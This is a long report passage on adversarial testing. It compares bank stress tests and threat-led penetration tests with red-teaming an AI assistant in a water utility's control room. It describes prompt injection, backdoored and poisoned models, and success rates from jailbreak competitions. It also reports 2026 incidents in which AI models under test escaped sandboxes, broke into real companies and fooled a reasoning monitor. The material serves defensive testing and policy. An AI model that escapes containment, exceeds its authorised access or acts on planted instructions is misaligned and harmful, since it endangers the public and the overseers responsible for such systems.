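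Checks on the banks' data were also limited. National supervisors checked the banks' calculations first, but the EBA had only 15 people to review data from 91 banks within a four-month exercise, whereas the American agencies had used more than 150 people for 19 banks in 2009. Some faults remained in 2018. The European Court of Auditors' *EU-wide stress tests for banks* (2019) found that the 2018 test excluded certain risky banks and was not severe enough for every country.

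Yet the 2011 test did give investors useful information. Petrella and Resti (2013), in *Supervisors as information producers*, noted that the EBA released about 3,400 data points for each of 90 banks. Their study compared tested and untested banks in a sample of 96, and found that share prices responded both to the detailed facts about the banks and to the simulated losses (summarised in Bianchi, *The Reasons Why the 2011 Stress Tests Did Work*). Investors could use the figures to judge the banks for themselves, even where the official verdict was too generous. Candelon and Sy, in *How Did Markets React to Stress Tests?*, found that the 2011 test was the only EU-wide test in the period they studied with a significantly negative market reaction. They concluded that how authorities govern a test can matter more to shareholders than the pass mark or the amount of data.

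### Why a supervisor might hold back

Economic theory helps explain why supervisors sometimes run mild tests or publish vague results. Suppose ten banks each owe 100 to lenders who can demand their money at any time. A sound bank's loans are worth 110 and a weak bank's are worth 80. Everyone knows how many banks are weak, but only the supervisor knows which. To repay its lenders, a bank has to sell its loans to investors.

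In calm times eight banks are sound and two are weak. If the supervisor says nothing, investors pay every bank the average value:

(8 × 110 + 2 × 80) / 10 = 104

All ten banks can repay their lenders because the sound banks in effect insure the weak ones. If the supervisor publishes everything, investors pay 110 for the loans of the eight sound banks and 80 for those of the two weak banks, which fail. In 1971, the economist Jack Hirshleifer described how information can destroy insurance that everyone would have wanted before they knew who would need it. In a 2014 review of the theory, Goldstein and Sapra applied this argument to banks that lend to one another. They expected the most damage in normal times, when few banks are weak and such lending works well.

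Now suppose a crisis leaves five banks sound and five weak. The average value falls to 95, so if the supervisor publishes nothing, no bank can raise the 100 it owes. Even the five sound banks fail, because investors cannot tell them from the weak ones. A sound bank cannot solve this by announcing that it is sound, since a weak bank would say the same. Publishing every bank's result would save the five sound banks.

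*Stress Tests and Information Disclosure* (Goldstein and Leitner, 2018) showed that a supervisor can sometimes do better by revealing only part of what it knows. In the example, it could give the same "pass" to all five sound banks and two of the weak ones. The average value of those seven banks is (5 × 110 + 2 × 80) / 7 = 101.4, so they survive and the other three fail.

Investors in the model know that a bank that passes may be weak, and the price they offer reflects that risk. Europe's supervisors, by contrast, wanted a pass to restore confidence in each bank, so when one bank that had passed failed, it cast doubt on the rest. The arrangement can also fail if sound banks know they are sound. A bank with loans worth 110 may refuse to sell them for 101.4 if it has an alternative, such as lending less to businesses. Investors then conclude that most sellers are weak and offer less, which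 drives out more sound banks. Economists call this a "lemons" problem, after the slang for a bad used car.

Publishing the results in full solves the lemons problem but can start runs. Lenders who learn that a bank owes 100 and has assets worth 80 will hurry to withdraw, because the bank can repay only those who withdraw early. The bank then has to sell its loans quickly, often for less than it would get with more time, which adds to its losses.

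Faria-e-Castro, Martinez and Philippon argued in *Runs versus Lemons* (2017) that a government with money to support weak banks can risk revealing more, because it can stop the runs that bad news might cause. In the crisis example, each of the five weak banks is 20 short, so a government with 100 to spend can publish all ten results and keep every bank open. A government with nothing to spend must either expose those five banks to failure or publish something less informative.

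Goldstein and Sapra also warned that analysts might do less research if official results seemed authoritative, and that banks might choose loans to improve their scores. Flannery and colleagues looked for these effects in the United States. Banks in the original test gained, on average, over four more analysts than other large banks did, and the analysts' forecasts did not become less accurate. The researchers found no sign that tested banks cut their lending to one another or significantly changed their mix of loans.

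This is reassuring about publishing results, but the study covers a mostly calm period in which few banks failed. Its data also showed only broad categories of loans, so a bank could have moved into riskier loans within a category unnoticed. And the Fed had not yet released its full models, so the study cannot show whether banks will game a test when they know how it works.

### The $700 billion behind the first test

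The American authorities had the money that this theory calls for. Kathryn Judge, a law professor, explains in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing* that Congress had already given the Treasury $700 billion, which it could use to recapitalise any bank unable to raise enough from investors. She calls this "critical to the rigor and credibility of the exercise". Regulators are reluctant to run a public test that may reveal bad news unless they can contain the consequences. With the money in place, the American regulators could choose a realistic scenario and report the results.

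Because the Treasury's money was available, banks also needed little of it to cover their shortfalls. According to Flannery and colleagues, the ten banks with shortfalls and several others raised $100 billion in common equity after the test, and only GMAC (later Ally Financial) drew on the Treasury's backstop. The movements in bank shares in February 2009 also fit Judge's account, since they followed news about how the government would treat weak banks.

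Europe had no common fund for rescuing banks in 2011. The European Court of Auditors pointed out that each government had to find its own money for banks that could not raise capital, and some of those governments were under financial pressure. A harsher test might have exposed capital needs that they could not meet. The comparison with the American test does not prove that the backstop made the difference, because the American test also covered fewer banks, had more staff per bank, and took place without a government debt crisis.

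### How far the comparison with AI goes

Judge wrote for a project by Microsoft, which develops AI and so has an interest in how governments test it. Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* groups bank stress testing with cybersecurity, as fields where tests may mainly reveal risks rather than trigger enforcement. That description fits Europe's capital guidance better than America's binding buffers. The larger difficulty is that bank tests rely on three things that testers of infrastructure AI lack.

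A bank's capital is a single number that measures its ability to absorb many kinds of loss. An attack success rate is also a single number, but it depends on the testers' skill, time and access. A rate of 1% may matter little if an attacker gets one attempt, but a great deal if the attacker can try thousands of times unnoticed. The rate also doesn't measure how much damage a successful attack could do. An assistant that can hide an alarm is more dangerous than one that can only misquote a manual, even if attackers succeed equally often against both.

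Banks and supervisors also have long records of how borrowers default in recessions. They accept the basic calculation, so they can debate the Fed's loss model. No comparable model exists for estimating the probability or cost of a blackout from a successful test attack on a control-room assistant.

Finally, a bank that is short of capital can sell shares or hold back dividends, and the extra capital will absorb losses whatever their cause. A repair to an AI system usually addresses a particular weakness, and the operator may have to wait for the developer to make it. The nearest equivalent to capital is a fallback, meaning staff and equipment that can keep the service running with the AI switched off. A fallback protects against failures the testers never thought of, and an operator can measure it, for example by counting how many hours a control room can run safely without its forecasting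 model.

The findings would also have a different audience. Households cannot leave a water company the way lenders can pull their money from a bank, and many water companies have no traded shares. Attackers might be the first to act on a bad result, so the published account would leave out technical details. The findings would often be most useful to other operators. Stress test results moved the share prices of untested banks with similar businesses, and operators that use the same AI product have even more in common.

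Judge's argument about the backstop also applies to AI in critical infrastructure. A supervisor that cannot let a grid operator's AI be switched off has a reason to order an easy test or play down the findings. The operator therefore needs a working fallback before testing starts, and small water utilities may need public money to provide one. The supervisor should also announce the consequences of a bad result beforehand, since uncertainty about them hurt the weaker American banks so much in 2009.

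Ireland and Dexia show the danger of publishing only that a bank passed. A report on an AI test should state what the testers tried, for how long, and which plausible attacks they left out. For example, "passed" would mislead readers if the testers had spent ten days trying to make an alarm assistant hide a warning but had never fed false weather data to the forecasting system used alongside it.

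## Simulated attacks on banks and nuclear plants

Finance also uses threat-led penetration tests, which are much closer to red-teaming than capital stress tests are. Hired attackers try to break into a bank's live systems with the methods of real criminals or hostile states, and a supervisor oversees the attempt. The Fed publishes each bank's projected losses from the stress tests, but a bank undergoing a penetration test hides it even from most of its own staff, and the detailed results stay confidential. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees mock armed attacks on power plants, publishes slightly more.

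### Who must take the European test

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has regulated financial firms' computer systems since January 2025, makes these tests compulsory for the most important firms. Article 26, *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (European Union, 2022), requires a test at least every three years, though the supervisor can ask a firm to test more or less often. Each test must cover several or all of the firm's critical functions and run on the live systems that support them, including outsourced systems.

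The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) is the technical standard that sets out the details. It follows TIBER-EU, a framework for simulated attacks that the European Central Bank published in 2018 and that national authorities could choose to adopt.

Authorities select firms mainly by size and by how much other firms rely on them. The default list includes systemically important banks, the clearing houses and securities depositories that complete trades, the biggest trading venues and insurers, and payment firms that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years. Authorities can exempt a listed firm if its risks do not justify a test, and they can add other kinds of firm, such as crypto companies. The Commission kept the group small because the tests are complex and can damage the systems they examine.

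### From notification to repair plan

A small control team inside the bank manages the test in secret, even from the bank's defenders, known as the blue team. An outside threat intelligence provider researches who might attack the bank and how, and the testers, or red team, then carry out the attack. A test manager at the public authority follows every stage and gives advice, and the authority must approve the main documents. The standard discourages authorities from letting test managers also supervise the bank during the test, partly so that the bank treats it as a chance to learn.

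| Stage | Main steps | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | The bank forms its control team, and its board approves the scope | 6 months from notification |
| Threat intelligence | The provider researches likely attackers and proposes scenarios | Usually about 4 weeks |
| Live attack | The testers pursue agreed targets | At least 12 weeks |
| Reports and replay | Testers and defenders each write a report, then go through the attack together | 10 weeks from the end of the attack |
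| Summary and repair plan | The bank sends both to the authority | 8 weeks after the authority accepts the reports |

A bank that ran the shortest permitted attack and used every deadline in full would need about 60 weeks (26 + 4 + 12 + 10 + 8), plus time for approvals. That is slow for AI, because a supplier could replace the underlying model before the bank finishes the repairs.

Suppose a bank includes its payment service in the scope. The intelligence provider looks for leaked staff passwords, web addresses that could pass for the bank's own, software with known flaws, and information about the bank for sale on the dark web. It then writes a report proposing scenarios, which must include threats to the availability of a service, the integrity of data and the confidentiality of information. The leader of the control team chooses at least three scenarios, at most one of which may involve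 a future or fictional threat rather than a known attacker.

The testers turn these scenarios into a plan with "flags", the targets they must reach. One flag might be the ability to create and approve a false payment. To reach it, the testers could trick an employee into entering a password on a fake login page, use that password to enter the network, and search for a route to the payment system. They report to the control team and the test managers at least once a week.

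If the testers get stuck, the control team can offer a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network. Real attackers may spend years on the outer defences, while testers have a few months, so a leg-up lets testers examine inner defences they might otherwise never reach. Their report must list any leg-ups. A tester who captures a flag after receiving an internal login has shown a weakness inside the bank, but not that an outsider could get in.

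If the defenders notice the attack and begin an emergency response, the control team must contain the escalation and propose a way to continue without revealing the test. If the test cannot otherwise continue, testers and defenders can work together for a limited period. The control team's leader can suspend the test if it threatens data, equipment or critical services. Attacks on live systems can crash them or corrupt data, so the testers must not deliberately interrupt a critical function. Afterwards, they must remove any malware or hidden access they installed.

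Once the attack ends, the control team tells the defenders what happened. The defenders list which of the testers' steps they detected and supply the matching log entries. The testers and defenders then replay the attack and explore ideas that the testers did not have time to try. The process therefore measures both whether an intruder could get in and whether the bank would notice.

The repair plan must give the root cause of each weakness, the proposed fix, its priority and expected completion, and the staff responsible. It must also describe the risks of leaving the weakness unrepaired and, where relevant, of repairing it. The test has no pass mark, and no formula turns the result into a penalty. DORA also requires firms to use the lessons in their regular risk assessments, and senior technology staff must report on them to the board at least once a year, according to the text published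 by the Council of the European Union.

### What the attestation proves

At the end of the test, the authority issues an attestation confirming that the test followed the rules. Its main purpose is to let authorities in other EU countries accept the test, so that a bank operating in several countries doesn't have to repeat it. The attestation must give the dates, the functions in scope, the length of the attack in days and whether the bank used in-house testers. It doesn't have to give any findings, so a bank that stopped every attack can receive much the same attestation as one that lost control of its payment system.

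Neither Article 26 nor the technical standard requires a bank to publish anything. The standard limits knowledge of a planned or ongoing test to those who need it and forbids testers from disclosing results without authorisation. Even reports to the authority must omit sensitive information if the authority asks. DORA therefore provides the compulsory adversarial testing that the proposal calls for, but not the public findings.

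The testers' independence is also incomplete, because the bank chooses and pays them. The bank must first show the authority that the testers qualify, and it cannot sign the contract if the authority objects. An outside team needs a manager with at least five years' experience and at least two other testers with two years each. It also needs five references and insurance against misconduct. A bank can hire a team that does not meet these requirements only in exceptional circumstances, and it must then take steps to reduce the extra risk.

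Banks that the European Central Bank supervises directly, known as significant institutions, must always use outside testers. Other firms can use their own staff with the authority's approval, but at least every third test must use outsiders. A firm tested every three years could therefore go nine years between fully external tests. According to ISO Docs' *Article 27, Requirements For Testers For The Carrying Out Of TLPT*, the authority must check that the firm has enough dedicated resources and has avoided conflicts of interest, and the threat intelligence provider must still come from outside the firm. The in-house team needs a leader and at least two other members, all of whom have worked for the firm or its group's technology provider for the past 12 months. If a firm mixes its own testers with outsiders, the test counts as internal.

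DORA lets a shared supplier, such as a cloud company, hire an outside tester directly when there is reasonable concern that testing one bank could disrupt the supplier's service to customers outside finance or expose their data. Several banks can then take part in one "pooled" test, which one of them directs. The same arrangement would suit an AI product that many power companies use. The testers would attack the vendor's product once, and each operator would then need to test only its own connections and permissions.

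A DORA test can include a bank's AI, since the scope covers any technology behind a critical function, but no rule obliges the testers to attack it. Testers who want to approve a false payment will take the easiest route, and if a stolen password is enough, they may never attack the fraud model. The bank could then have a valid attestation even though nobody had tested its AI. A supervisor could prevent this by asking for a flag that testers can reach only through the AI, such as getting the fraud model to pass a payment that it should block.

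### CBEST and its anonymous reports

The Bank of England launched a similar scheme, CBEST, in 2014, and it was one of the models for TIBER-EU. As in the EU, a firm hires an intelligence provider and testers, the testers attack live systems, and the firm agrees a repair plan with its supervisor. The main legal difference is that supervisors use CBEST with firms they consider important, while DORA makes testing a legal duty on a three-year cycle.

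British regulators also publish more about the results, in thematic reports that combine the findings of many CBEST tests without naming the firms. Recurring problems include weak passwords and access controls, unpatched or badly configured systems, poor separation between parts of a network, slow detection of intruders, and staff who can be tricked into helping an attacker.

Other firms can check their own systems against such a list, and attackers learn little from it because they already try these methods. But a customer cannot tell which bank had the problem, and a bank that ignores a weakness faces no public pressure to fix it. Anonymous reports would also work badly in a sector with few operators. If a country has only three grid companies, readers may be able to guess which one a report describes.

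### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

American nuclear plants face a physical version of the same test. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 requires the NRC to evaluate security at nuclear power plants at least once every three years, using "force-on-force" exercises. Mock attackers try to get past the plant's guards and disable the equipment that keeps the reactor safe. Participants use laser equipment instead of live ammunition, and other guards protect the plant during the exercise.

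The exercise follows the "design basis threat", the NRC's description of the attackers that a plant must repel. The exact number of attackers and their weapons are secret, but the plant has a defined standard to meet. The government is responsible for defending against anything stronger, such as a foreign army. A rule for AI would need a similar definition, because almost any system will eventually fail if testers have unlimited time and inside access. The rule could, for example, require an alarm assistant to withstand an attacker who can edit maintenance notes but cannot log in to the control room.

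Unlike the defenders in a DORA test, a nuclear plant's guards know that an exercise is coming. The notice gives the plant time to arrange extra guards and safety precautions, and it reduces the risk that a guard will mistake an actor for a terrorist. The exercise is therefore a better test of how well guards can fight when prepared than of how alert they are on an ordinary night. If it exposes a serious weakness, the plant must add temporary protection at once and make the permanent repair later.

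The best-known controversy concerned the mock attackers. In 2004 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, chose the security company Wackenhut to supply them. Wackenhut also employed the guards at about half of the country's nuclear plants, so in many exercises it would provide both sides and have a commercial reason to want its guards to win. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, questioned the attackers' independence that year.

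The Energy Department's inspector general had already reported, in January 2004, that Wackenhut guards at the Y-12 nuclear weapons site in Tennessee saw computer simulations of the planned attacks before a 2003 drill. The case shows how easily advance information can spoil a test, though it is not evidence of cheating at a power plant, because the Energy Department, not the NRC, oversees Y-12. The NRC defended the arrangement by saying that its own staff designed and judged the exercises and that it required a clear separation between attackers and guards. Congress did not ban the arrangement in the 2005 act, but it told the NRC to mitigate conflicts of interest that could influence the results.

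The same act requires a yearly report to Congress in classified and unclassified versions. The public version gives the number of inspections and counts the findings by severity, but leaves out how the attackers got through and which weaknesses they used. Members of Congress can read the full version, so they can check the regulator's work even though the public cannot. A CBEST thematic report explains what kinds of things go wrong, while the NRC report better shows how often they do. A public report on AI tests could do both, as long as it left out usable attack instructions.

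The rules for the exercises may become less strict. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its reactor security requirements to reduce unnecessary burdens, with final rules due within 18 months. An act of Congress requires the exercises, so the NRC can change how it runs them but cannot abolish them by itself.

### Britain's argument over AI stress tests

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised British regulators for taking a "wait and see" approach to AI in finance. It said the Bank of England and the FCA must carry out "AI-specific stress testing" to prepare firms for market shocks caused by AI. It also wanted the government to designate the major AI and cloud companies as critical third parties by the end of the year, which would bring them under the financial regulators' oversight.

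Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the criticism on 1 April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026). She agreed that stress tests and scenario analysis are valuable for understanding AI but did not commit the Bank to a separate AI test. The Bank would study scenarios for AI's effect on the economy and markets, then make sure its existing stress tests covered a wide enough range of outcomes. It was also working to add AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests.

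Breeden described one project that examines the behaviour of AI itself. The Bank and foreign authorities are developing simulations to find out when AI trading agents might "herd", meaning that they all buy or sell at once. If many funds used similar agents that sold when prices fell by 5%, the first sales would push prices down further and trigger more sales. Each agent might pass a test on its own, because the danger comes from how the agents interact. The work could also explore how to design the agents' goals to reduce that danger. It does not test any particular firm's agent.

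Breeden argued for restraint because financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that threatened the whole financial system, although the risk could grow quickly. That was a reasonable argument about market-wide shocks, but it is a weaker argument against testing individual systems, because a bank's customers can lose money through a flawed AI system long before it endangers other banks.

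A separate proposal is to test the models that banks buy. The Global Treasurer's *Why the UK is Mulling a Centralised Testing Regime for Banking AI* reports that Harriet Rees, chief information officer of Starling Bank and the government's AI champion for financial services, suggested a common testing regime for general-purpose models. Each bank now does its own checks on the same few models, mostly from American companies. One independent assessment could replace much of that work and give small banks access to expertise they could not afford. The leading candidate to run it is the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI.

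A common test would examine the developer's model before a bank connects it to anything, so each bank would still have to test its assembled system. The common test might persuade a developer to fix a fault when no single bank has the influence to do so, but banks might also take a good result as a reason to skip their own tests.

### The turn towards attackers who use AI

During 2026 the authorities turned to a different danger, the cyber skills of the most advanced models, known as frontier AI. In a joint statement with the Bank of England and the Treasury in May, the FCA warned that these models already exceeded the abilities of a skilled practitioner, at greater speed and lower cost. The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey (2026), was more cautious in a July letter to the Treasury Committee. He wrote that success in a test environment did not prove that models could reliably attack well-defended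 targets, and that developers still restricted access to the strongest ones, though he warned that these limits might not last. The November summary of the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described further growth in the abilities of AI agents and of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

Bailey pointed out that AI could cause trouble even without an attacker. If it helps firms find many more flaws in their software, they will have to install fixes faster, and a rushed fix can cause an outage. He expected future tests to focus more on several firms failing at once and on faults spreading through shared suppliers. The Bank was also considering whether some critical services should have a backup facility to provide a minimum service after an attack. An AI testing rule would also need this kind of fallback.

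Bailey wrote in his letter that the Bank could not publicly disclose what it knew about individual firms' preparations and defences because it was supervisory information. He gave Parliament an overall assessment instead. A public testing rule would have to override that practice, at least for high-level findings.

In September, Bailey argued that testing mattered more than regulation and that powerful AI systems had to be understood and controlled before regulation was addressed (Harding, 2026, *Enhanced AI testing trumps regulation, says Bank of England governor*). Testing and regulation are hard to separate in this proposal. Firms can test voluntarily without new rules, but a regulator needs legal powers to make a reluctant operator take part, get access to a supplier's product and publish what the testers find.

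The Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* describes the next planned test, in which important firms take part voluntarily at the Bank's invitation. In earlier rounds, firms modelled the effects of a hypothetical disruption, and in 2024 they also attended workshops on how they would respond. CORST therefore has little in common with a capital stress test or a simulated break-in. The 2022 scenario was corrupted data in a retail payment system, the 2024 test covered services that financial firms provide to one another, and the 2026 test is about the failure of a cloud provider. The Bank publishes themes rather than results for each firm, and the themes from the 2026 test are due in summer 2027.

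The 2027 round will include a frontier AI scenario that examines how firms and the wider sector respond to disruption and restore services, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The Bank is also updating CBEST to reflect what attackers can now do. It scheduled an exercise for December 2026 on how the authorities would coordinate during several incidents involving frontier AI. In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 88% of firms expected frontier AI's cyber abilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks over the next two years.

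AI might also feature in the Bank's next system-wide exploratory scenario, which follows a financial shock through banks, funds and markets. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported in October that AI turmoil was one option and that the Bank had made no decision. The current exercise, on private markets, already includes a fall in the value of AI companies. That part of the exercise measures how much investors and lenders could lose on AI, so a bank that uses no AI could still do badly.

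These exercises are easy to confuse because all of them could go by the name "AI stress test":

| Exercise | Does it test a bank's own AI? | Does it test defences against attackers who use AI? |
|---|---|---|
| DORA test | Only if the scope and flags include it | Only if a scenario includes such attackers |
| CBEST | Only if the scope and targets include it | Increasingly, as the Bank updates it |
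| CORST 2027 | No, it covers response and recovery | Yes, through a hypothetical scenario |
| December 2026 exercise | No | It covers coordination between authorities |
| Trading simulations | No, they study how AI agents interact | No |
| Common model testing (proposed) | Only the developer's model | No |
| Next system-wide scenario (undecided) | No, it would cover financial losses | No |

None of the British plans would, by December 2026, require an outside tester to attack the AI a particular bank uses and publish an account of the result. CBEST already requires firms to find testers, protect live services and agree on repairs, so a rule for banks could add AI targets to that process. Water and power companies without a comparable scheme would have to build one first.

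## How an adversarial test of an infrastructure AI system is run

An adversarial test of an AI system follows the same broad steps as other security tests. The testers and the operator agree which harms matter, what the attacker can do and how much access the testers will have. They choose between a test bed and the live system, carry out the attacks, score them, repair the flaws and test again. Spring and Bawa argue in *AI Red Teaming*, a post for CISA, that AI testing should be part of ordinary software testing, because conventional software can also be dangerous and erratic. In 1986 a software flaw in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, led to several deaths. Flaws of that kind are hard to reproduce because they appear only when operations run in the wrong order. An attack on an AI system can likewise fail once and succeed a minute later, so testers have to repeat their attempts.

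In this invented example, a water utility's control room uses an assistant built on a language model. The assistant summarises alarms, answers questions about the plant and drafts changes to pump speeds and chemical doses, which a member of staff must approve. It reads sensor data, maintenance notes and bulletins from equipment suppliers. A separate machine-learning model forecasts water demand. The threat of attack is realistic, since WaterISAC's *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025), a notice to the water sector, warned that attackers increasingly target industrial control systems.

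### Harms, attackers and access

The test starts with a list of outcomes an attacker must not achieve, such as getting the assistant to hide a low-chlorine alarm, draft a dangerous dose that staff then approve, or reveal a map of the pipe network. Each outcome needs a definition testers can check, such as "chlorine stays outside its safe range for ten minutes while no alarm shows on the screen". Otherwise the testers and the utility will argue about whether an odd answer counted as a failure.

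Published lists of AI harms are of limited help to testers. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak et al., 2025) describes three public red-teaming exercises and reports a common criticism that popular risk categories are too general for a particular use. A tester can't learn from a category such as "harmful advice" which chlorine dose is dangerous, so the water utility's engineers have to help write the list of harms to test for.

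Writing the list may expose a fault before the test begins. CISA advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control. If the assistant can change a dose without approval, the utility should remove that power before it pays for a test.

The utility then chooses an attacker model, a description of what the attacker can read and change, and how long the attack may last. The attacker might be a contractor who can edit maintenance notes, or a criminal who has taken over a supplier's email account.

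The standard vocabulary for the attacks themselves comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, its taxonomy, separate predictive AI, such as the demand forecaster, from generative AI, such as the assistant. They note that predictive systems still dominate industrial use, so a testing rule written only with chatbots in mind would miss most of the AI in a typical plant. Four kinds of attack matter most for the utility:

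| Kind of attack | What the attacker does | Example at the utility |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Alters the input to a finished model so that its output is wrong | False sensor readings make a leak look like normal flow |
| Poisoning | Corrupts the training data or the model itself | False past readings teach the forecaster to expect too little demand |
| Privacy attack | Extracts information about the training data, the model or files it can read | Repeated questions draw out parts of the network map |
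| Planted instructions (indirect prompt injection) | Hides commands in material that a language model will read | A maintenance note tells the assistant to leave out an alarm |

Poisoning is the hardest of these to test for once a model has been trained. A poisoned model can contain a backdoor, so that it behaves normally until its input includes a trigger that only the attacker knows. Testers without the trigger could run thousands of trials and see nothing wrong. They would need to trace where the training data came from, or train a copy on corrupted data to see how much corruption it takes to cause harm.

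Vassilev and colleagues don't recommend how much risk is acceptable, because that depends on how the system is used. If a law required testing, someone else, probably the sector's supervisor, would therefore have to decide how well a system must perform.

The testers' access also affects what the result means. In a "black-box" test they see only what an outsider would see. In a "white-box" test they also see the system's inner workings, such as its standing instructions or the reason a filter blocked a message. More access makes an attack easier, so it makes a successful attack less alarming and a failed one more reassuring. If the utility and its suppliers allow it, testers can start as outsiders and get more access when they are stuck, as with the leg-ups in bank tests.

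### Test bed before live plant

CISA's guidance recommends starting on infrastructure built for testing. Simple simulations come first because they are quick to change. More realistic trials follow, including "hardware in the loop", where real control equipment operates in a test set-up. The AI system should be tested further in the live plant only after it has done well enough in these earlier tests.

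The utility could first connect a copy of the assistant to simulated pumps and feed it invented alarms. It could then connect a real pump controller to a simulated pump. In the last stage, the assistant would read live data, but its drafts would go only to the testers. Threat-led penetration tests at banks run on live systems, but a bank can often reverse a bad payment, while a utility can't recall water it has already pumped into homes.

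A test bed can show that the assistant drafts a dangerous dose, but not whether a tired night-shift employee would approve it. To find out, the utility would have to have real staff review drafts on the simulator without telling them which ones were false.

CISA recommends regular red-teaming of AI in industrial control as one of several kinds of monitoring. It also advises operators to log the AI's inputs and outputs and to set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation. The guidance does not specify how many attacks to run or who should run them.

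### Why tests need containment

During 2026, AI models under test repeatedly broke into real outside systems. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had exploited a previously unknown software flaw to escape an isolated test environment. They then reached the working systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The disclosure led Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to review 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs.

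Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which Anthropic had asked a model to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in a testing partner's environment had left the connection open.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. A research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after identifying the target as real. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three organisations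 by the time it published, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case that the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online.

The AI in these incidents was the attacker, whereas the water utility's assistant would be the target of the test. But testers also use AI to generate attacks. If an AI attacker is told to stop a simulated pump, and the test bed has a forgotten connection to the plant, it could stop a real pump.

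The utility's testers should therefore check that the test bed has no route to the plant or the internet, rather than rely on a supplier's assurance. The instructions to any AI attacker should list the systems it may touch. Anthropic's prompts set no such limits, and the company thinks clear ones would probably have prevented the incidents. Someone also has to watch the logs and be able to stop the test.

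Physically disconnecting an AI attacker from outside networks is a stronger safeguard than monitoring it with software. In a longer assessment in September, Anthropic tested a monitor that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. It would not have flagged the Mythos 5 attack, because the model kept writing that it was in a simulation and the monitor treated this as true.

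### How often attacks succeed

Once the test bed is sealed, the testers can start attacking. They usually begin with attacks that have worked elsewhere, then adjust them based on how the system responds.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a spring 2025 competition that produced the largest body of public results. Over a month, almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make 22 AI models break their rules in 44 simulated settings. In one, an attacker got a medical assistant to disclose another patient's records. More than 62,000 of about 1.8 million attempts succeeded, and participants got every model to show every targeted kind of misbehaviour.

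Instructions planted in data succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the model. This difference matters to the utility because it can vet the staff who type questions to its assistant but has much less control over who writes the notes and bulletins the assistant reads.

The organisers also replayed 4,700 of the best attacks against 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. A single attempt caused violations in 20% to 60% of the targeted behaviours, depending on the model. With ten attempts per behaviour, the figure approached 100% for most models.

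A follow-up competition focused on planted instructions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the model took the harmful action and concealed it from the user in its final answer. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attackers had some unrealistic advantages, since they could read the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. Successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

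Newer models do considerably better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives results on a test from Gray Swan, which hosts the competitions. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded in 5.5% of cases against Claude Opus 4.8, 2.8% against Fable 5, 2.6% against Mythos 5 and 2.0% against Opus 5. When Opus 5 worked as a web-browsing agent, no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios. Anthropic describes the later Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far against planted instructions on the external benchmark. Gray Swan now repeats its competition regularly and has added a three-week contest against complete agent products, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

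A model's good score does not guarantee that it will do well in an industrial task. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested instructions planted in industrial documents, and 1,953 of 3,000 attempts (65.1%) succeeded. In predictive maintenance, attacks meant to falsify the output succeeded 97% of the time, while those meant to suppress information succeeded 27% of the time. If the utility's assistant behaved the same way, an attacker could more easily make it misstate a dose than omit an alarm, but only testing the assistant itself would show whether it does.

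The experiment closest to the utility's situation used a simulated nuclear control room. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gave one language model all five jobs in an operating team, from senior reactor operator to safety adviser. Attackers could pose as outsiders or company staff, send false supplier documents, or speak through a compromised AI helper. They could send up to ten messages per session and received a short report on the effect of each. The attacker succeeded in a session if the plant lost any of six critical safety functions.

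The researchers recorded the attackers' messages and replayed 149 sessions against four small or medium-sized models. Between 8.7% and 12.1% of the sessions ended with the loss of a safety function. The simulator works in text and does not model reactor physics in detail, and fixed rules stood in for the human who approves important actions. The result is therefore better evidence of how an AI team responds to deception than of the danger to a real reactor.

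### Keeping score

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) defines three measures that cover most needs. The first is the attack success rate over a set of test cases. The second, "success at N", is the share of cases in which at least one of N attempts works. The third, "utility under attack", is the share of normal tasks the system still completes during an attack.

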